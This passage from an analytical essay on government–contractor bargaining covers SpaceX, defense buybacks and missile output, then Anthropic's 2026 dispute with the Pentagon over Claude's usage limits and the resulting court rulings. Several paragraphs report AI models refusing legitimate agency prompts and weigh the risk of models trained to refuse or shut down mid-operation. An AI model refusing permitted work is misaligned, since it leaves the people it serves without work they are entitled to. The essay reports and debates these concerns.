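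SpaceX was also much less dependent on the government than a traditional prime contractor. Musk said that month that he expected $15.5 billion in revenue for the year, about $1.1 billion of it from NASA. The Pentagon provided additional revenue, but the company's satellite internet business, Starlink, had millions of paying customers. Substantial commercial income is unusual among big weapons suppliers, though the AI company Anthropic had the same advantage in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

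Even so, the government's dependence gave Musk only limited leverage. At the height of the quarrel he announced that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then withdrew the threat within hours. Retiring it would have lost SpaceX a contract worth about $5 billion and given every agency a reason to pay for a replacement.

Musk had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump. The donations did not stop Trump from threatening SpaceX's contracts, which survived because nobody else could do the work. This fits lock-in much better than capture. It also counts against Melman's account, in which the government is like a head office and should be able to discipline contractors as its divisions. The government kept more freedom over work it had not yet awarded, and Fox Business reported that Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in Golden Dome, the planned missile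 defense system.

### The order on share buybacks

The government next tried to control what contractors did with their profits. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which returns cash to the investors who sell and usually raises the value of the remaining shares. The four largest contractors apart from Boeing spent $89 billion on buybacks and dividends from 2021 to 2024, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Letter on Stock Buybacks* (2026). Trump complained that this money should have gone into factories.

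On 7 January 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting*, that barred major contractors from buying back shares or paying dividends "at the expense of accelerated procurement and increased production capacity". It required the defense secretary to identify within 30 days any important contractor that was underperforming, investing too little of its own money or producing too slowly. The order was milder than Trump's statements, which had ruled out buybacks and dividends altogether until companies delivered on time and on budget. Much of its force depended on terms the Pentagon would write into future contracts.

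Contractors responded with a compromise. Breaking Defense's *As defense primes try to mollify Trump, dividends seem likely to continue* (2026) reported that RTX, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris said they would keep paying dividends. Northrop Grumman ruled out buybacks, while Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics would not say whether they would do the same. One analyst said that companies treat buybacks as optional but that cutting a dividend alarms investors, some of whom may hold only dividend-paying shares.

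In August, Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the order was working. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026), compares the first quarters of 2025 and 2026:

| Company | Buybacks and dividends, early 2025 | Early 2026 | Capital spending, early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $1.5 billion | $816 million | $454 million | $511 million |
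| RTX | $890 million | $915 million | $513 million | $546 million |
| Northrop Grumman | $782 million | $401 million | $256 million | $167 million |
| General Dynamics | $983 million | $622 million | $142 million | $203 million |
| Boeing | 0 | 0 | $674 million | $1.2 billion |

Payments to shareholders fell by about $1.4 billion, or roughly a third, across the four companies that made any. Lee and Warren say that each of the four cut its payments dramatically, but in their table RTX's payments rose slightly.

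Lee and Warren's claim about investment is much weaker. They say the companies raised capital spending by over $650 million instead of paying shareholders. Nearly all of the increase came from Boeing, which had paid its shareholders nothing in either period and so had no payouts to redirect. The other four raised capital spending by a combined $62 million, or about four cents for each dollar they stopped paying out, and Northrop Grumman's fell by a third. But one quarter is a short time to expand factories, and the companies' plans for the full year were more ambitious. Lockheed Martin forecast $2.5–2.8 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $1.6 billion, and General Dynamics planned an increase of about 75%.

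Some of that would have happened anyway, since companies with large orders need more factory space. Boeing's chief executive said the company had invested in the F-47 fighter before it had the contract, as part of its strategy for winning it. The week's news was also good for shareholders on balance. Trump attacked buybacks, but he also called for a $1.5 trillion defense budget, and a company that expects much larger sales gives up little by forgoing buybacks for a year. A month after the order, the share prices of the five largest contractors had recovered, according to RealClearWire's *There'll Be Consequences* (2026).

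Some contractors made no concessions. GE Aerospace, an engine maker, raised its combined buybacks and dividends from $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion. Lee and Warren cite it as a company that paid shareholders more while investing less, but by their own figures its capital spending rose by more than half.

Taxpayers for Common Sense wrote in September that the industry had largely paused buybacks, but only voluntarily, and hoped to avoid a binding law. Jamison (2026) reported in *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved limits in June as part of the 2027 defense authorization bill. Trade groups objected in July (Williams, 2026, *Defense Business Brief*). Like the repair language in the same bill, the limits had not become law by 5 December.

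*Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg signed a memo in August directing the Pentagon to develop software that would give it automated access to contractors' financial systems. This may matter more for bargaining than more conspicuous measures, because continuous access would reduce the advantage contractors get from knowing their own costs better than the Pentagon does.

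### The government as part owner

Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* describes Galbraith's plan for the government to buy defense contractors. Once a firm depended on government business beyond a certain level, the Treasury would exchange US bonds for its shares. The country could then keep skilled teams together when there was little work for them. Time doubted that many Americans would accept the plan. Keeping those teams employed would also cost taxpayers money, and in the 1970s they were already paying for aircraft plants that were more than half empty.

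The proposal to nationalize defense contractors came back in August 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Lockheed Martin "basically an arm" of the US government and said that officials were discussing stakes in defense companies. The Stimson Center's *Is nationalizing the defense industry such a bad idea?* argues for taking full or partial nationalization seriously, partly because public ownership could reduce the industry's lobbying of Congress. Nationalization would probably end the hiring of lobbyists with shareholders' money, but members of Congress would still face local pressure. They already defend the military's own repair depots so well that the law reserves at least half of depot maintenance money for government workers. Congress also didn't need a manufacturer's encouragement to save the A-10.

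So far the government has bought minority stakes. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines the rare-earth metals used in missile and aircraft magnets. The Pentagon became the company's largest shareholder and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, which had bought Aerojet Rocketdyne after regulators stopped Lockheed Martin from buying it.

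Owning a small stake in a supplier hardly protects the government from high prices. If it owns 15% and overpays by $10 million, at most $1.5 million comes back as its share of the profit. The stake also gives officials a reason to avoid a second supplier, because competition would improve their bargaining position but reduce the value of the government's shares. However, the government's money can create capacity that no private investor would pay for. That was the stronger argument in the case of MP Materials, because China dominated the market and could undercut any newcomer.

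A Senate panel has noticed the conflict of interest and proposed limiting the Pentagon's direct equity investments, creating an oversight board, and requiring regular briefings, according to Williams (2026) in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

### Missiles for the Iran war

Dependence can also discourage a supplier from investing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Pentagon asked the industry to make more weapons, but companies barely increased their investment. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense calculated that General Dynamics' defense businesses spent 2.1% of their sales on plant and equipment in 2025, down from 2.6% in 2021–2022, and that Lockheed Martin's share had stayed at about 2.2% since 2022.

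Critics blame buybacks for contractors' failure to expand production, and the companies did have the cash. But a company with one customer also takes a risk when it builds a factory, because the Pentagon may cut its orders, as it has after past wars. Suppose a missile line costs $100 million and earns $20 million a year, so it needs five years of orders to break even. If the orders stop after three years, the company loses $40 million, and it can't sell the missiles elsewhere without the government's permission. A long contract reduces this risk far more than a request for more production does.

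In January 2026, Lockheed Martin agreed to raise its output of PAC-3 interceptors, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, from about 600 a year to 2,000 a year over seven years. That same month, Trump called RTX the contractor "least responsive" to the Pentagon's needs. A few weeks later, RTX signed a multiyear agreement to make more of five weapons, including the Tomahawk cruise missile. RTX agreed to the increase Trump wanted, but it also got the long-term demand that contractors had been asking for.

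War with Iran then made the need urgent. In March, *Warren, Lawmakers Agree With Trump* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, noted that the White House had called contractors in to discuss making more ammunition. CBS News' *Trump expected to meet with defense contractors Wednesday amid Iran peace talks* (2026) reported plans for another meeting in June. Urgency weakens a buyer's bargaining position, because a new supplier of interceptors would need years to build and test its first one, and a president can't credibly threaten to stop buying missiles he is asking companies to make faster.

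In October 2026, Lockheed Martin reported a record $292 billion in unfilled orders, helped by one multiyear PAC-3 contract, and announced its 24th consecutive annual dividend increase, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lockheed Martin Q3 2026* (2026). A company making three times as many interceptors should have a longer order book, so these results do not prove that it overcharged anyone. The price of an interceptor before and after the deal would be better evidence. The same results show that the company was also exposed to risk, because its costs on the next batch of F-35s had begun to exceed what the government had authorized. It was spending in the expectation that its main customer would eventually sign.

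The government is also trying to gain alternatives by creating capacity. In August, Trump directed the Pentagon to invest in shipbuilding and establish a new shipyard (Edwards, 2026, *White House Directs DOW to Expand Shipbuilding Investment*). If the yard ever builds submarines, it could strengthen the Navy's position in negotiations with its two submarine builders, but not for many years.

### When each side has had the upper hand

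| Collision | At stake | The government's alternative | The company's alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtiss-Wright, from 1948 | Fighter and engine orders | Many rival designers | Airline engines, for a time | Company left the field |
| Lockheed, 1971 | Survival of the company | Production under a bankruptcy court | None | Narrow rescue by Congress |
| A-12, 1991 | Who pays for an overrun | Older aircraft and the F/A-18 | Other military work | Cancellation, then 23 years of litigation |
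| SpaceX, 2025 | About $22 billion in contracts | Few rockets, no other crew capsule | Starlink and commercial launches | Most contracts too important to cut |
| Buybacks, 2026 | Use of profits | Write stricter terms into new contracts | Little other business for most primes | Fewer buybacks, dividends continued |
| Missile output, 2026 | Speed of production | Hardly any in the short run | Decline to build new factories | More output in return for long contracts |

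The government has won disputes with contractors when it could buy something similar elsewhere or do without the weapon. Both were true of the A-12, and the end of the Cold War made it much easier to do without the plane. Contractors have done best when the government needed a product soon and only one company could supply it. Commercial income strengthens such a company further, though SpaceX's contracts would probably have survived without Starlink, because the government had no other way to launch its astronauts.

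Size alone has protected companies less than the capture account implies. Curtiss-Wright was a giant and still declined, and Lockheed survived in 1971 by a single vote in the Senate. Many people stood to lose quickly and visibly if Lockheed failed. Curtiss-Wright's decline took more than a decade, and other companies hired many of its workers, so Congress never faced a deadline for deciding whether to rescue it.

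The timing of a dispute also matters. The Pentagon was able to consider giving SpaceX a smaller share of Golden Dome in the same weeks that it found SpaceX's existing contracts impossible to replace. Presidents also seem to find it easier to change what companies do with their profits than who supplies the weapons. Investors bore most of the cost of the buyback order, and rising budgets compensated them.

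The private arsenals account fits these cases best of the three. The government let Curtiss-Wright's owners lose their position and made the A-12 contractors absorb heavy losses, but it kept the Columbus plant busy and kept ordering from McDonnell Douglas. The account fits SpaceX less well because SpaceX, unlike an arsenal, has millions of private customers. It also explains little about prices, which depend on how badly each side needs a deal at the time.

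These six cases are not a fair sample. They became known because one side refused to give way in public. A contractor with real influence might settle its disputes before anyone outside the Pentagon heard of them. In the more ordinary cases that Karpoff and his coauthors studied, the largest contractors did have an advantage.

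## Frontier AI developers as military suppliers

A supplier that doesn't need the Pentagon's money can reject its terms, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, did in February 2026. The Pentagon responded by trying to stop everyone who does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. The Pentagon seems to have had less trouble finding another supplier than removing Claude from the systems that already used it.

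### From Project Maven to rented AI

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its use of AI to find targets and produce other battlefield intelligence. Google was the main industry partner until 2018, when thousands of its employees protested and the company withdrew. Palantir soon took over Google's contract (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). Google's exit did the Pentagon little lasting harm because other companies wanted the work, and seven years later Google itself signed an agreement to build military AI.

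The project's most important product is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that American forces have used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. It holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and its AI tools use that data to recommend targets. Toh and Mullins write that taxpayers paid to develop the platform but that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies.

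The government usually gets rights to technology it pays for, but a company can still own a system in which the government has broad rights, and sellers of commercial software usually license it on their own terms. The Pentagon's bargaining position depends more on whether it could hire another company to run and improve the platform than on who owns it. A license from Palantir suggests that it could not, but the answer depends on the license's terms.

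The tools in Palantir's platform include Claude and OpenAI's models. The Pentagon therefore depends on Palantir for the platform and on an AI developer for the model, but it can replace the model without replacing the platform.

A developer that rents a model to the military has limited control over it. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the military's prompts to Claude, or change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds that developers replace these models with newly trained ones rather than updating them like ordinary software. In a dispute with the Pentagon, a developer can therefore withhold its next model, but it can't disable the one already installed.

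### What the 2025 agreements contain

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Their contents were largely secret until September 2026, when *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. Many pages are heavily redacted.

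The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that include logistics, military intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreements provide for the companies and the military to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that under these terms, company engineers work "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting.

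The Pentagon gets help from people who understand how the models behave, and the companies learn what the armed forces want before anyone writes a formal requirement, an advantage traditional contractors have long had. The prototypes also became the basis for the AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks, so the companies that built them were well placed to get later work.

Unlike most weapons programs, this one kept several companies at work. The four agreements could cost at most $800 million in total, about a quarter of what the government spent on the alternative F-35 engine before cancelling it. Keeping a choice of suppliers was cheap mainly because the developers were already building their models for commercial customers.

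A developer can restrict what the military does with a model by forbidding certain uses in the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Refusals can cause unintended problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that declined some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

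One of the released documents calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, and that it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon removed it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a paper agreeing to a contract version with the same number as the disputed document. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation.

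Either way, the Pentagon wanted the clause. If OpenAI is right, it got the Pentagon to drop the clause without a public fight, which suggests that developers have some bargaining power when they negotiate privately.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

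The Pentagon had worked with these limits for some time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The disagreement began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

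Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law protects people less than it appears to. The Pentagon answered that elected officials and those who report to them, not a software supplier, should decide how to fight. People can accept both sides' arguments, since Anthropic's are about what the rules should be and the Pentagon's is about who should make them.

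Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account that the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that many other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it bars the product from those systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

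The two threats are hard to reconcile. A buyer has no reason to demand more of a product it believes endangers its systems, and little reason to compel a supplier if it has good substitutes. The threats make more sense as bargaining tactics than as assessments of Claude.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

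Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to contractors' military work.

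### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had issued designations under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Anthropic could challenge one designation in federal district court but had to take the other directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

| | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the law | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal procurement generally |
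| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why Hegseth acted, according to the court | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused contract terms |

The government's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, leaving the Pentagon with a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to request an exception to one of the company's limits. This is the most troubling fact in the Pentagon's favor, because no commander wants to call a supplier during an attack. The court in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any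 other say over operations.

By August the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into military systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Judge Rita Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on Anthropic's statements to the press, which made the punishment unlawful retaliation for speech. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose a different AI supplier.

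Lin relied partly on the government's inconsistency, including Michael's friendly email of 4 March. The government argued that officials angry about Anthropic's public statements would not have kept negotiating. Lin thought they would have punished the company in public and then made a quiet deal. The email fits both explanations, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is harder for the government to explain, because he made it three days before the designation.

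In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026, No. 26-1049), the D.C. Circuit majority ruled that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the supply chain risk designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026) and not from its speech.

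The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on an important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend any sabotage. This is true, but it applies to every contractor with a monopoly on spare parts, and if it were enough for a designation, the Pentagon could designate Lockheed Martin over the F-35.

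Katsas's concern about models that stop working is more specific to AI. Anthropic's inability to switch Claude off does not fully resolve it, because before delivering a model, a developer could train it to refuse certain military tasks. As Lin pointed out, that risk would remain even if Anthropic had signed the clause on lawful uses. It would also exist with other developers' models. The Pentagon can reply that a company that insists on limits in its contract is more likely to build them into its model. That is a fair reason to test Claude carefully or buy something else, but a weaker reason for a designation, which also frightens away other customers.

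Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

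Because the two courts applied different laws, their rulings can both stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but under Lin's order it cannot stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated business. The courts contradict each other on motive, though, and more judges may have to consider that question. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

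### How hard Claude was to remove

The General Services Administration and the government's personnel office cut off access to Claude on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to stop using them.

The difference probably reflects how each agency used Claude. An agency can block a chatbot that employees use for drafting in a few minutes, and they can go back to working without it, but removing a model from a larger system is harder. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

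The military also could hardly replace part of a targeting system as it was going to war. Duffy notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, with the help of Anthropic's tools, hours after Hegseth's announcement.

In October 2026, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was reportedly relying more on OpenAI but still struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems. For the struggle, they cite news reports from March, when the removal had barely begun. Those reports show that switching was difficult at the start, but not how much of Claude remained in the fall. Toh and Mullins have better support for their claim that nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether it has found an adequate replacement.

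Switching between AI models should still cost much less than switching between fighter jet makers. The new developer already has a finished product, so the Pentagon doesn't have to pay for another design or factory. It does have to get the new model approved for classified work, connect it to military data, test it and retrain the people who use it. Approval alone can take more than a year, as it did for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google and xAI had all been working with the Pentagon since 2025.

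The Pentagon would pay some of these costs even if it never changed supplier, because it tests every new version of Claude before using it. Suppose that testing and installing any new model costs 10, and that changing developer adds 5 for rewriting software and retraining staff. Leaving Anthropic then costs an extra 5 if the Pentagon is about to upgrade anyway, but the full 15 if it has to replace a model that still works well. The removal order forced military users to switch developers on Hegseth's schedule rather than at their next upgrade, which may explain some of the trouble they had.

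The government's interest in Anthropic's next model is better evidence of dependence than the slow removal. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it around then, within about six weeks of another part of the Pentagon labeling the company a danger to national security. On 17 April, Amodei had what Anthropic described as productive talks about Mythos with senior White House officials.

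### How quickly rivals signed

OpenAI's announcement came within hours, but the contract papers suggest the Pentagon had prepared its alternative earlier. OpenAI had agreed to its expanded contract on 6 February, almost three weeks before Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline. Hegseth therefore had good reason to tell Amodei that other suppliers were available.

In the bargaining model, the Pentagon has a strong outside option against any one developer as long as another will sell it a comparable AI model on the terms it wants. Its position would have been much weaker if OpenAI, Google and xAI had also insisted on Anthropic's two limits. How well such contractual restrictions hold up depends on the most accommodating competitor, as Google's employees also discovered in 2018.

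How much OpenAI conceded is less clear. In a memo to employees on 27 February, which the news site The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei had just lost business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. Toh and Mullins say more cautiously that the Pentagon's newer deals with AI firms appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

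The industry's response was divided. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, but employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic, because their members feared similar treatment. Weapons makers likewise compete for orders while lobbying together on the rules.

### What each side had to lose

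The Pentagon is a small customer for at least some of these companies. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the agreement could have supplied less than 5% of its revenue that year. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, of which $100 million is roughly 0.03%. By comparison, the US government provides about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue.

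These percentages cover only the 2025 agreements. They exclude any secret contracts and sales through partners such as Palantir and the cloud companies. Comparable figures for OpenAI and xAI are not available, nor is a reliable total of military revenue for any of the four developers.

The designation threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of its contract did. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about it, and defense contractors began to review their use of Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon.

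Anthropic made these estimates to win a lawsuit, so they may be high. Lin's March injunction also prevented much of the damage, at least temporarily. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company. Even so, if the $2 billion estimate is roughly right, the full ban would have cost Anthropic 20 times as much in a year as losing its direct agreement.

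SpaceX's private customers made it less dependent on the government, and Anthropic's made it possible to turn down the Pentagon's terms. But many large companies do some business with the military, so a supplier with a broad commercial base also has more customers whom the Pentagon can scare away. Anthropic's government contract was a small part of what it stood to lose, whereas a traditional prime contractor has little to lose except its government contracts.

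In the bargaining model, such a threat should make the company give way. Anthropic knew about the threat on 24 February but refused two days later. It may have valued its limits, or its reputation for keeping them, more than the money. It may also have expected the courts to stop the ban. A company that saw only a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion would have an expected loss of $200 million, which a company of that size could bear.

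Other suppliers can't be sure that courts would protect them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups that supported Anthropic, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If the ruling stands, the next developer to disagree with the Pentagon will have more reason to settle privately, and outsiders will be less likely to learn which side conceded.

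### Whether the Pentagon won

The Pentagon got much of what it wanted. It signed other AI firms on terms that appear to suit it better, and an appeals court upheld its right to exclude Claude. Michael said one lesson was that the military's rules can't be put "in the hands of one private company". The Pentagon can now point to what happened to Anthropic whenever another supplier asks for limits.

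Toh and Mullins accept that the Pentagon won the immediate fight but argue that it still depends on a small group of technology firms. They trace this to the late 1970s, when the government began to give up its own capacity to develop and maintain military technology. During the Second World War, government planners had set prices and allocated materials. They argue that because the military now mostly rents its AI, it has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind decisions about whom to attack. They add that the Navy can't move one of its cloud systems off Microsoft's Azure service without rebuilding it.

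Both views can be right, because the Pentagon can defeat one supplier and still depend on suppliers as a group. It could do without Anthropic because it had three other developers under contract. But it has no comparable model of its own, so if it had lost all four, it would have had to give up its plans for AI. Losing Anthropic was still a setback, since Claude was the first such model on the Pentagon's classified networks and Hegseth himself had praised its capabilities.

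Toh and Mullins want the government to keep buying commercial AI but rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee the most important parts, particularly the systems that collect and organize military data. They admit that this would be expensive and inefficient at first. Data is a sensible place to start because it stays in place, along with the software connecting it to military users, when one model replaces another. Developers release new models often, and several companies make good ones. If the Pentagon controlled the data and that software, it could reconsider its choice of developer at every upgrade and bargain harder with Palantir.

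## National-security arguments and AI companies' influence on policy

AI developers could gain influence over policy without selling the Pentagon anything, as long as officials believe that the country must stay ahead of China and that only a few American companies can keep it there. The argument that this would give developers a hold like a weapons contractor's has four steps:

1. Rivalry with China makes the success of American AI companies a national interest.
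2. Officials therefore give the companies favorable rules, help with electricity and government business.
3. The companies grow, and the government relies on them for more of its work.
4. Officials then hesitate to regulate or punish them, so the companies can ask for more.

National-security framing presents a policy question mainly as a matter of defense or rivalry with another state. American officials frame AI this way. When President Trump released his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he declared that America would win the AI race, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China*. But the government can want the country to lead in AI without caring whether the leader is OpenAI or Google, much as it kept an aircraft plant in Ohio busy after Curtiss-Wright had left it.

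### What the companies asked for

In February 2025, the White House science office invited comments on what the plan should contain. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a capable model that anyone could download. OpenAI (2025) wrote that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The company cited this rivalry to support requests on almost every subject that affected its business.

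OpenAI wanted the government to defend the position that training a model on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no permission or payment. It argued that Chinese developers would use the data anyway, and that the race would be "effectively over" if American companies could not. Meta wanted Trump to settle the matter by executive order, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

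State legislatures had introduced 781 AI bills by early March. OpenAI argued that such laws help China because a state can enforce them against a company in San Francisco much more easily than against one in Hangzhou. It proposed that developers voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and knowledge in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Google also asked for federal rules to replace a "chaotic patchwork" of state ones and opposed making developers liable for what their customers do.

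The companies also wanted help with electricity. Anthropic (2025) expected training a single frontier model to take five gigawatts by 2027 and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the industry by then. OpenAI suggested exempting some projects from environmental review on national-security grounds and using the Defense Production Act to move data centers up the queue for turbines and transformers. It also favored government commitments to buy computing power, much as missile makers ask for long contracts.

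The companies disagreed on exports. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier and no limits on how much computing power they could buy. Anthropic wanted tighter controls. It asked the government to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for that market, and to lower the limit of 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, that a buyer in the middle tier could order without review. Meta was mainly concerned that the government might restrict the export of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

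Platformer complains that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. This is a good reason to doubt that DeepSeek changed their minds, but its emergence could still strengthen the case for those policies. Anthropic used the same rivalry to ask for more government oversight. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most of its test questions about making biological weapons, and concluded that the government needed the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or American. It added that if tests revealed critical risks, the law should require developers to look for such risks.

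### What they got

Trump released the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan includes removing regulations, supporting open models and infrastructure, and reviewing federal funding for states based on their AI rules, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policies. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations matched its own, including faster permits for data centers and power.

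| Request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A declaration that training is fair use | Not in the Action Plan |
| Protection from state AI laws | Executive pressure on the states, but no federal statute |
| Faster permits and more electricity | Adopted as policy in the Action Plan |
| Support for open models | Adopted as policy in the Action Plan |
| Easier chip exports to friendly countries | The government dropped the three-tier rule and promised a replacement |
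| A ban on H20 sales to China | Restricted in April 2025, then allowed again that July |
| Government testing of frontier models | In the Action Plan, then in a June 2026 order |

The list exaggerates the companies' influence because the administration already wanted much of what they requested, including lighter regulation. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order in his first days back in office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and when the administration invited comments, it asked how to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements".

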